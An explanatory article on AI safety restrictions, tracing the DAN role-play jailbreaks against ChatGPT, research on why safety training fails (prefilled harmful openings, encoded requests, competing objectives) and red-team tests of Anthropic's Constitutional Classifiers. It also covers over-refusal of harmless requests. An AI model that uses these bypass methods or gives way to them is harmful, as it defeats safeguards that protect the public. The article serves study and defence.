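# How restrictions on AI model behaviour are bypassed, tightened and loosened

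## What AI developers restrict and how the restrictions are built

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Companies train these models on enormous collections of writing, and most people use them through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The training text includes material on fraud, weapons and abuse, so a model with no further treatment will often supply such material to anyone who asks. Developers therefore impose restrictions, which are rules about what a model may output or do, together with the technical means of enforcing them. The rules cover text, images and computer code, and also actions, since many models can now operate software on a user's behalf.

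Ordinary users, researchers, criminals and rival developers have all tried to get around these rules. Which methods work, and how quickly a developer can respond, depends on where in the system the restriction is applied.

### One request and the points at which it can stop

Suppose a student in a virology laboratory asks a chatbot why her cultures of a respiratory virus keep failing. She has an ordinary reason for asking, but the answer might also help someone who wanted to grow the virus as a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model the company released in September 2026, lists this kind of troubleshooting among the help that the model's safeguards restrict. The chatbot is hosted, meaning that the model runs on the developer's computers and the student only exchanges text with it. This gives the developer six places to intervene, the first of them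 long before she types anything.

A developer can remove documents on a subject from the training data before training begins, because a model that has read nothing about a subject has little to offer on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for biological threats. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist and sends documents with two or more of them to a small AI system, which estimates the probability that the content is dangerous. The filter removes documents that score above a set threshold. Only the developer can do this, and it is the slowest layer of restriction to change, because a new filter has no effect until someone trains a new model on the filtered data. Even a model ignorant of virology can still use a virology paper that a user pastes into the conversation.

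Safety training comes after the main training run and teaches a model to decline certain requests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the general method, which also shapes tone and helpfulness. The developer first trains the model to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then the model writes its own responses to a range of prompts, a set of reward signals rates them, and each update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The model will probably refuse the student's question if it resembles prompts for which refusals were rated highly. This layer is also controlled only by the developer. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new training of this kind, which suggests that developers can change this layer every few weeks or months.

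The system prompt is far quicker to change. It consists of standing instructions that the developer, or an operator (a business that builds its own product on the model), places before the user's text. A school that offers the chatbot for homework might use the system prompt to rule out all laboratory advice. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o overly flattering, and OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. On the Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Users do not normally see the system prompt, but they can sometimes get a model to reveal it. A well-known jailbreaker obtained the texts from before and after the edit, and the programmer Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*.

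Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller AI systems that check a model's requests or outputs and block those they classify as forbidden. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a fast classifier over every conversation to flag messages that touch on biology, chemistry or computer security. Flagged messages go to a slower model, which sorts the response into a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category. In some higher-risk settings, a further classifier reads the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) and can pause an answer partway through while another check runs. A flagged request may still get a response. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that adds instructions to the system prompt when it detects a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware. Some developers use a fallback, which sends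 the blocked request to a less capable model.

The developer can retrain a classifier, or adjust the score at which it blocks, without changing the main model. Classifiers are therefore well suited to urgent repairs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) mentions a rapid-response programme that works around the clock on newly discovered bypasses.

Unlike the restrictions described so far, account checks depend on who the student is. When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may monitor it more closely, move it to a stricter setting of the same model, suspend it or ban it. The company also applies tighter rules from the outset to users it believes are under 18. Verified access, by contrast, loosens restrictions for users who have proved who they are and what they work on, and the student's laboratory could apply to a programme for life-science organisations. In OpenAI's own tests on tasks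 that required a working demonstration of a security flaw, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% under standard access and 92% under the programme for vetted defenders. A developer can move a single account from one setting to another at any time without changing anyone else's chatbot.

The last restriction is the usage policy, the written or contractual rules on what customers may do with a model. A user may never read it, but the developer's staff start from it. Anthropic tests its models against its policy before release and builds its classifiers to detect violations. The policy also covers conduct that filters cannot detect, such as what a company does with an answer after receiving it. The penalty for a violation is loss of service, and Anthropic advises business customers to attach an identifier to each of their users so that Anthropic can trace a violation to one person. A developer can rewrite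 a public policy in a day, but changing a negotiated contract requires the customer's consent.

Most of these restrictions disappear when a developer releases a model with open weights, which means that anyone can download its parameters, run it and alter it. Whoever downloads the model writes the system prompt and decides whether to run any classifier, and the developer has no account to suspend. Only the effects of training-data filtering and safety training remain in the model. Safety training is vulnerable to fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small dataset to change its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues, summarising earlier work, write that several hundred training steps or fewer consistently undo the existing protections. The developer also cannot recall copies already in circulation.

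### Learned tendencies and fixed rules

A few restrictions on AI models apply however a user words a request, just as a cash machine refuses any withdrawal larger than the account balance. Anthropic checks uploaded images against databases of known child sexual abuse material by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints of files. A suspended account also stays suspended whatever its owner writes.

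Most of the others rely on learning from examples, because harmful requests take too many forms to list in advance. The same question can arrive in another language, in fragments over an hour, or inside a short story. Developers therefore train a model or a classifier on many examples so that it generalises to new cases. The resulting restrictions are probabilistic. Safety training makes a model very likely to refuse in situations that resemble the examples, but less reliable in unfamiliar ones. The system prompt has the same weakness, since the model receives it as text, like the user's words, and gives it priority only because training has made that likely.

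A model that rarely gives a forbidden answer on a single try can still be likely to give one over many tries. If the probability is *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1%, the chance over 100 tries is about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better than the formula suggests. In one of OpenAI's own tests, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help on all *n* attacks.

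### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its restrictions were meant to prevent. The word comes from earlier computing. In 1979 the Unix operating system gained a command, chroot, that confined a program to one part of the file system, and programmers called the confined space a jail. Twenty years later, the Unix descendant FreeBSD officially named a stronger version "jail". "Jailbreak" may first have meant breaking out of one of these. The word became common after 2007 through iPhone owners who removed Apple's limits on what software they could install, and by early 2023 the press was using it for prompts that got around ChatGPT's rules.

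Jailbreaking a chatbot only loosely resembles jailbreaking a phone. A phone jailbreak exploits a particular flaw and modifies the device, and Apple can close the flaw once its engineers find it. Someone who jailbreaks a hosted chatbot leaves the model unchanged and finds wording that only weakly triggers the refusals it learned in training. The developer can train the model against that wording and close variants, but no test can show that no other wording will work. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour rather than one answer, is more serious because an attacker who has found one need not search again for each new question. OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all current chatbots, and says it aims to make them hard to find.

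Developers try to find jailbreaks before attackers do through red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to break a system's restrictions to find weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI engaged four private organisations and told them which layer had blocked each attempt, information that an outside attacker lacks. It also used AI systems to attack the model automatically. One part of that automated effort used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time. The searches found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to close.

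### Two errors, and dual use

Every restriction lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones, which are called false positives. A classifier gives each request a score and blocks those that score above a threshold the developer picks. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but some errors will remain wherever the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap.

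Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. In a hypothetical set of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It blocks 95 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests are harmless. Some developers also deliberately block requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, as in the case of Claude Fable 5.

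Better classifiers cannot prevent every mistake, because a request often does not reveal its purpose. A capability is dual use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Someone who asks how to open a door lock without the key may be a locked-out tenant or a burglar, and the correct instructions are the same for both. Such cases are common in computer security. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Claude's filters block requests to search compiled programs for flaws because attackers do this more often than defenders, even though some people have innocent reasons. OpenAI warned before the launch of Astra that its checks would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security. With verified access, developers try to get around this problem by considering who is asking when the request alone does not reveal enough.

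### Who wants the prohibition

The same technical layers can enforce any rule, whatever its origin, and the cases differ a good deal in who stood behind the rule.

Many prohibitions reflect the developer's own view of harm. Anthropic assesses possible uses of Claude for five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy) and considers how likely and how widespread the misuse would be. The law doesn't require most of the resulting rules, and another company may set different ones.

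Developers have less discretion over content that is already illegal, such as child sexual abuse material, which most countries prohibit. Laws written specifically for AI mostly leave companies to choose which outputs to forbid. The few governance frameworks that exist for general-purpose systems concentrate on transparency and risk assessment, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, 2025). They mostly call for companies to examine and disclose risks.

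Public or commercial pressure can lead developers to tighten or loosen a rule. No law prohibited GPT-4o from flattering people, but OpenAI reversed the update that caused the flattery within days, after monitoring early use and reading user feedback. Complaints about needless refusals press developers to loosen rules, because customers who cannot get work done have reason to try a competitor.

The remaining kind is a state's political demands. A government may want a model to avoid subjects that embarrass it, as with the Chinese censorship in DeepSeek-R1, or may object to a developer's own limits, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Political demands can be hard to separate from legal requirements, because a government can write them into a statute. A useful test is whether the rule protects a person the output would injure or the government's own position.

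The nine cases begin with role-play prompts against ChatGPT in 2022 and run to the events around Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Five questions apply to each of them:

- What did the developer restrict, and at which layer?
- Who wanted the restriction?
- How did people bypass or contest it?
- What did the developer or the state then change?
- What did the change cost ordinary users, in blocked requests, lost features or demands for proof of identity?

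## Role-play prompts against ChatGPT, 2022 to 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and relied heavily on safety training to restrict it. The company's own content policy ruled out hate, self-harm, sex, violence, harassment and deception, and the model had also learned to avoid giving opinions on controversial subjects. Microsoft and Meta had each withdrawn an earlier AI system after its output made headlines, and OpenAI wanted to avoid having to do the same, according to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023).

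In December a 22-year-old college student, whom the newspaper calls only Walker, posted a prompt on Reddit that told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, short for "do anything now", to whom OpenAI's restrictions did not apply. In character, ChatGPT answered questions that it normally declined. For example, it gave an opinion of Hitler and named a culprit for the Kennedy assassination. Walker had taken the idea from users who were making the chatbot imitate a computer terminal or a spiteful teenager. Anyone could copy and change the prompt without technical skill.

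### Patches and new versions

Some users found within days that the prompt no longer worked. Even as DAN, ChatGPT refused certain questions, including some about covid-19, and reminders to stay in character did not help. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI had intervened. The company declined to comment and rarely discusses individual fixes, so the evidence for a deliberate patch is mostly the timing. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said in December that the company was updating the model every week, which would have been often enough to patch the prompt in that time.

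According to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, developers usually make such patches by adding tricks that worked in red-teaming to the training data, so that the model learns to resist them. The account comes from Preamble, a safety company that works with OpenAI and had begun setting language models against each other because searching for tricks by hand was slow.

Reddit users responded by rewording the prompt and numbering the versions. Eventually, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough. DAN 5.0, posted on 4 February 2023, added a points game in which the character would cease to exist if it refused too often. No user could carry out that threat, but many reported that it worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told The Washington Post that the model was only choosing probable next words. Compliance is a plausible continuation of a text that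 contains a threat, even if the threat is empty.

DAN 6.0 followed on 7 February. Futurism's *DAN vs ChatGPT* reports that by then the creator of DAN 5.0 suspected OpenAI had weakened that version. When a Vice journalist tried the method, ChatGPT accepted the role but still refused to say the worst word it knew or reveal a government secret.

People wrote role-play prompts for various reasons. Walker wanted to find the limits of a new tool. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) describes others who treated it as a game. The creator of DAN 6.0 told Vice that he objected to political bias in ChatGPT and wanted to expose it. Vice rejected the complaint, arguing that the restrictions countered prejudices that models absorb from internet text. Most of the examples in the press were offensive or false rather than dangerous in practice, though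 the same method could get ChatGPT to give advice on committing crimes.

### How well the prompts worked

The press accounts depend on screenshots and on users' reports of their own successes. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the prompts more systematically in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord chat servers, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. They classed 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Three people then checked a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

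To sort the jailbreaks, the researchers counted the single-character edits separating each prompt from every other, linked pairs that were sufficiently alike, and ran a clustering algorithm on the resulting network. It found 131 clusters of similar prompts, which the study calls "communities". About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. The 11 larger ones included the original DAN prompt with its close variants, and a more elaborate family that combined role-play with several other techniques.

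Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

The researchers took 13 uses that OpenAI's policy prohibited and had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each. They combined every question with five prompts from each of the 11 larger clusters and asked each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 trials per model. A trial counted as a success only if the response answered the question rather than describing the subject in general terms. Another language model, ChatGLM, scored the responses and matched human judgements in about 90% of 400 test cases, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

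GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak. The figure is high because the policy also covered requests such as political campaign material and tailored legal advice, which the model usually supplied. Questions about illegal activity are a better test, since the model normally refused them. It answered 5% of those when asked directly, 52% on average with a jailbreak, and all of them with the most effective jailbreak. Five jailbreak prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

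The earliest of those five had been online for over 240 days, but it may not have worked that whole time. Better evidence comes from tests that ran the same 55 prompts from the larger clusters on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Answered with no jailbreak | Average success with a jailbreak | Success of the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
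| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The prompts lost almost none of their effectiveness between March and June, which seems to contradict Reddit users' complaints of patches within days. One possible explanation is that Shen and colleagues tested fixed versions of the model that OpenAI supplied to software developers, while Reddit users were on the website, where the company could make changes more often. The prompts that people kept sharing had also probably survived earlier patches.

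### Three explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A chatbot is trained to continue text in a probable way, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals do not conflict for most requests, but a jailbreak is written so that refusing would break a harmless-looking instruction and would also be an improbable continuation of the text. If the training towards the other two goals outweighs the training to refuse, the model answers.

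The paper applies this explanation to DAN by name. The prompt's long list of instructions about the character exploits the model's training to follow instructions, and requiring the model to open its reply in the character's name makes it less likely to refuse.

To test the idea, the researchers compared jailbreak prompts with altered versions, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. A prompt that fixed the opening of the reply got GPT-4 to give forbidden answers to 22% of the requests, but only 6% when a neutral greeting replaced that opening. A prompt that discouraged the usual language of refusal succeeded for 25% of the requests, and for none when its instructions were reversed. These differences amount to five and eight requests, so their sizes are rough estimates, but both are in the expected direction.

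The DAN history also fits this explanation, since users added more instructions and more pressure to comply as refusals got stronger. But the explanation does not predict which goal the model will follow. It is as consistent with ChatGPT's refusals to the Vice journalist as with the earlier successes, so the altered prompts are stronger evidence for it than the sequence of DAN versions.

Wei and colleagues call their second cause mismatched generalisation. The main training run covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can have abilities that safety training did not address. Their clearest example is a request written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not decode such requests and mostly gave no usable answer. GPT-4, the more capable model, could decode them and gave forbidden answers to 34% in the most effective version of the test.

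Mismatched generalisation, the second cause, fits DAN less well. DAN prompts were in plain English and did not disguise the forbidden question. Role-play also worked better on the weaker model, with the best such prompt succeeding for 97% of the requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% on GPT-4. Mismatched generalisation does help explain the patches. If OpenAI trained the model on examples of DAN, it would have learned to refuse that wording and close variants but not more distant ones, which is roughly what users reported.

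The researchers cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. The role-play prompt that succeeded for 75% of the requests on GPT-4 failed every time on Claude, but the training did not protect Claude against other approaches. A combination of other methods succeeded for 84% of the requests, and at least one method worked for each of the 32.

A third explanation comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, in which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training mostly changes a reply's first few tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. They compared versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma from before and after safety training, measuring how far the two versions of each model differed in their predictions for each next token of a harmful answer. The difference was large over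 the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The probability that a model gives a complete harmful answer is the probability of the answer's first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that first token. If these are 0.001 and 0.9, the product is 0.0009, so the model looks safe. But training has reduced only the first number, so if something in the prompt makes the reply start with that token, the chance of getting the rest is still 0.9.

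In experiments, the safety-trained Llama 2 opened with one of two stock refusal phrases for 96% of 330 harmful instructions. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of them, but to only 2% when the researchers made its replies begin with an apology and a refusal. When they started the safety-trained model's reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42% of the time.

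Qi and colleagues trace this to how training examples are produced. People who write example answers do not start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. When developers instead reward a model for its own replies, it soon opens nearly all its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, so the training has little chance to correct what the model would have written after a different opening.

As a test, the researchers gave Llama 2 further training that included 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal, and the 42% fell to 3%. On the same set of instructions, an attack that uses a computer search to find disruptive strings of text still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%, so depth is only part of the problem. The shallowness may also explain why brief retraining can remove refusals, a technique also relevant to DeepSeek-R1.

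DAN prompts commonly made ChatGPT begin its reply with the character's name instead of an apology, which avoided the opening where safety training has the most effect. This is probably the most specific explanation of why they worked. It fits less well with a large family of later prompts, which typically asked for two replies, an ordinary one and then one from the character. If only the opening of the whole text mattered, a refusal in the first reply should have carried over into the second. The effect may apply to the start of each reply. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this directly, because the test requires GPT-3.5's parameters from before and after safety training.

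The three explanations are compatible. Once a role-play instruction has prevented the usual refusal, the model's training to continue text plausibly makes it more likely to finish the answer. However, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the two causes in *Jailbroken* as a prominent hypothesis and says that the specific reasons for failure are still poorly understood.

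### Why one patch leaves the others open

Against the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, about 71% of the 55 prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time, including some that had previously been the most effective. Shen and colleagues then put harmless questions, such as a simple sum, inside these prompts, and the model refused those too. They inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. The safeguard seems to have responded to the text of the jailbreak, regardless of the question inside it.

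That kind of safeguard depends on recognising a prompt's text, which users can reword without changing its effect. When the researchers reworded the prompts slightly, the best success rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. On average, they needed fewer than ten attempts to do better than the original wording. A few obscure prompts also survived the patch. Of 129 sampled from the smaller clusters, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

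Developers also cannot train a model on wordings they have never seen. Some Discord users asked others not to share prompts on public sites, apparently to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

OpenAI could not simply have blocked role-play, because a rule broad enough to catch every DAN prompt would probably also have caught many ordinary requests for games and interactive stories. Shen and colleagues mapped the prompts by meaning and found that most jailbreaks were close in meaning to such requests.

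Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models would solve the problem. The method OpenAI had described for an earlier model penalises safety training for moving the model too far from its original predictions, so the conflict between goals is part of the method at any model size. More capable models can also handle new kinds of input, which safety training then has to cover. And because simple techniques can be combined, the number of possible attacks grows much faster than the list of known techniques.

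*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* recommends that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a weaker filter may fail to interpret the text it checks. The filters of 2023 fell far short of this. In tests by Shen and colleagues, OpenAI's own moderation classifier lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks by nine percentage points, and two outside tools lowered it by two or three. Developers later built much stronger safety classifiers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

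### Refusing harmless requests

The patches also led to refusals of harmless requests. GPT-3.5 refused a simple sum, and Claude v1.3 refused a harmless control request inside a role-play prompt. Both cases involved text written as a jailbreak, so they do not show how often ordinary users ran into the problem. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the share of questions that GPT-3.5 answered when asked without a jailbreak stayed at about 41% from March to November. On that measure, OpenAI had tightened its response to jailbreaks without making the model more reluctant to answer direct questions.

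*XSTest* (2023) tested for needless refusals more directly, using safe prompts designed to resemble unsafe ones. Llama 2 refused a substantial number of them, which the paper attributes to oversensitivity to particular words that are common in harmful requests. A model with this problem might refuse to explain how to kill a process on a computer.

Removing the system prompt that came with Llama 2 reduced false refusals but left many in place, which suggests that safety training also caused them. Adding a system prompt that told a model to be careful made unsafe answers less common but needless refusals more common, the same trade-off as with a classifier's threshold.

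Better training can reduce that trade-off. Qi and colleagues gave Llama 2 extra training that made several kinds of attack much less successful, while the model's score on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. However, that test measures the quality of answers to ordinary instructions and is not designed to detect false refusals, as *XSTest* is.

### What has changed since 2023

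The success rates above are for models now several generations old, and a DAN prompt from 2023 is not a useful test of current ones. Researchers have also worked on the shallowness of safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state reflects harmful content more and more clearly as a harmful answer continues, but that this hardly shows in the ordinary words of the answer. The signal becomes readable when researchers insert the markers that normally open the model's turn. A safeguard could therefore check for harm at any point in a reply, even after the model has begun a harmful answer.

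*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) proposes a new method of safety training. Across three models, it suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as a standard method. Suppression was still 2.7 times as strong on average between the 20th and 100th tokens, well past the opening of the response. The models also became better at resisting attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer. This is direct progress on the weakness that Qi and colleagues described, but it does not by itself extend safety training to kinds of request that the training never covered.

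In 2026 The Indian Express reported that researchers in Italy could still get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems by changing the style of their requests. Anthropic told the newspaper that its protections have several layers and that bypassing one does not bypass the others. The newspaper also reported that developers leave some known loopholes open because closing them would block legitimate work, such as testing a company's own network for weaknesses.

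## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the tests of them

Anthropic tried to fix jailbreaks by training its models to refuse the attacks that red-teamers had found, but the refusals did not carry over reliably to other settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code. Its researchers therefore put safety classifiers around the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how they built the classifiers and reports the first tests.

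The restriction covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It came from Anthropic itself, whose Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that more capable models need. In early 2025, the policy allowed the company to release a model able to help with such weapons only if safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A jailbreak would bypass those safeguards.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a person without scientific training would need help with nearly all of them. The answers would have to be detailed and reliable, since a novice cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one. A jailbreak that works on one question in twenty would therefore be of little use.

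### From a written list to a working filter

The process starts with what Anthropic calls a constitution, a list in plain English of the kinds of content to allow and to forbid. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the list allows recipes for mustard and forbids recipes for mustard gas. The allowed categories are meant to limit false positives, because a classifier trained only on forbidden examples might learn to block anything that mentions chemicals.

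Next, the researchers turn the list into training examples. They use a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to be useful but not to refuse, to write requests in every category and answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers multiply the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also have a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Finally, they add harmless requests collected from contractors, so that the classifiers are trained on plenty of ordinary text.

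The researchers then train two classifiers, each a smaller or similar language model adapted to the task. The input classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers. It also learns to block users' attempts to set up a code with the main model, because a coded answer might get past the second classifier.

The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore still watch the answer appear word by word.

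Training the output classifier is difficult because each example is labelled only as a whole, and a harmful answer may open with the same words as a harmless one. At first, the training compares the classifier's estimate at every token with the label of the whole answer. It then gradually shifts to using the highest estimate so far. This matches how the system works in use, where an answer is stopped as soon as one estimate exceeds the threshold.

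If Anthropic learns of a new danger or a new kind of attack, it can edit the list, generate fresh examples and retrain the classifiers.

### Red-teaming the prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part over two months. It offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and participants' own reports that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

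To grade the results, the researchers collected answers to the same questions from a model without safeguards and listed the important facts in them. An attack succeeded on a question if the answer scored at least half as well against that list as the unguarded model's answers did. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, though the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

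One report seemed to show a complete success, but only because a programming error in the software around the classifier let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised an alarm.

Many of the better attacks exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got very long answers that happened to contain many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues think these answers would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest.

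The researchers deliberately made the prototype strict, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. The test is good evidence that a very strict classifier can withstand months of skilled attack, but no company could sell a chatbot that refused almost half of its users' requests.

Willison objected to the goal of the contest because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues publish the partial successes, with a simplified calculation of how much they would help an attacker. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of getting through ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard.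 A real attacker could try a failed question again or look up the answer elsewhere, so Willison's objection is still reasonable where only one or two steps are difficult.

### A version with fewer refusals

For a second version, the researchers expanded the list of allowed content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. This version covered only chemical weapons. They tested it with 10,000 jailbreak prompts they had generated automatically, including some designed to get past classifiers.

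The classifiers cut the share of these prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary conversations that the system refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation.

The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and the increase was not statistically significant. Refusals rose more for questions about chemistry. When the researchers applied the improved method to the wider list that included biological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate on live traffic was about 1.74%.

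The 4.4% figure also calls for caution because no human attackers had worked on this version. A person can study each refusal and adapt, which automatically generated prompts do not do.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic put a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the classifiers online and invited anyone to try to get past them. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total on more than 300,000 chats.

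Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak. It classed another's as borderline, because the method had to be given parts of the answer to the last question and changed for some of the other questions. The remaining two participants' jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria for a universal one. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

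The successful methods included role-play, coded text and replacing revealing words with harmless ones. All were already known, and role-play dates back to the DAN prompts of 2022. The classifiers made known techniques harder to use, but they could still work.

Anthropic points out two ways in which the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, whereas a person trying to build a weapon would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the week. In normal service, it could watch for accounts that repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers against whatever those accounts had found. But the challenge was harder in another way, because participants had only a week, and a state or a well-funded group would have longer.

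### Claude Opus 4 and the cheaper successor

Anthropic first put the classifiers into live use in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4 as the first model released under a stricter set of safeguards, intended to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need these safeguards, but its policy required them unless it could show that a model fell well short of the danger level, which it had not yet done.

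Besides its live classifiers, Anthropic looks for jailbreaks with more powerful classifiers that do not run in real time. It also exempts some users from the blocking, a form of verified access.

Further testing found two weaknesses in the original design. In *reconstruction attacks*, the user breaks a forbidden request into pieces that look harmless separately, and the model reassembles them. In *obfuscation attacks*, the model disguises its answer so that a classifier checking only the answer does not detect the forbidden content. Both attacks work because one classifier checked only the request and the other checked only the answer.

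In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer alongside the request. This took 50% more compute than the original pair, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

The first saving came from using two stages, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra. A small classifier passes anything suspicious to a larger one. False alarms at the first stage do not bother users because they only lead to a second check.

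The second way to reduce computation was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. At each token, the probe multiplies each of the main model's activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier.

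A single odd token can produce a high score by chance, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the decision is based on a weighted average of their scores. Together they work better than either does alone because they tend to make different mistakes.

Red-teamers attacked each design in turn, this time trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gave.

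| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 system.

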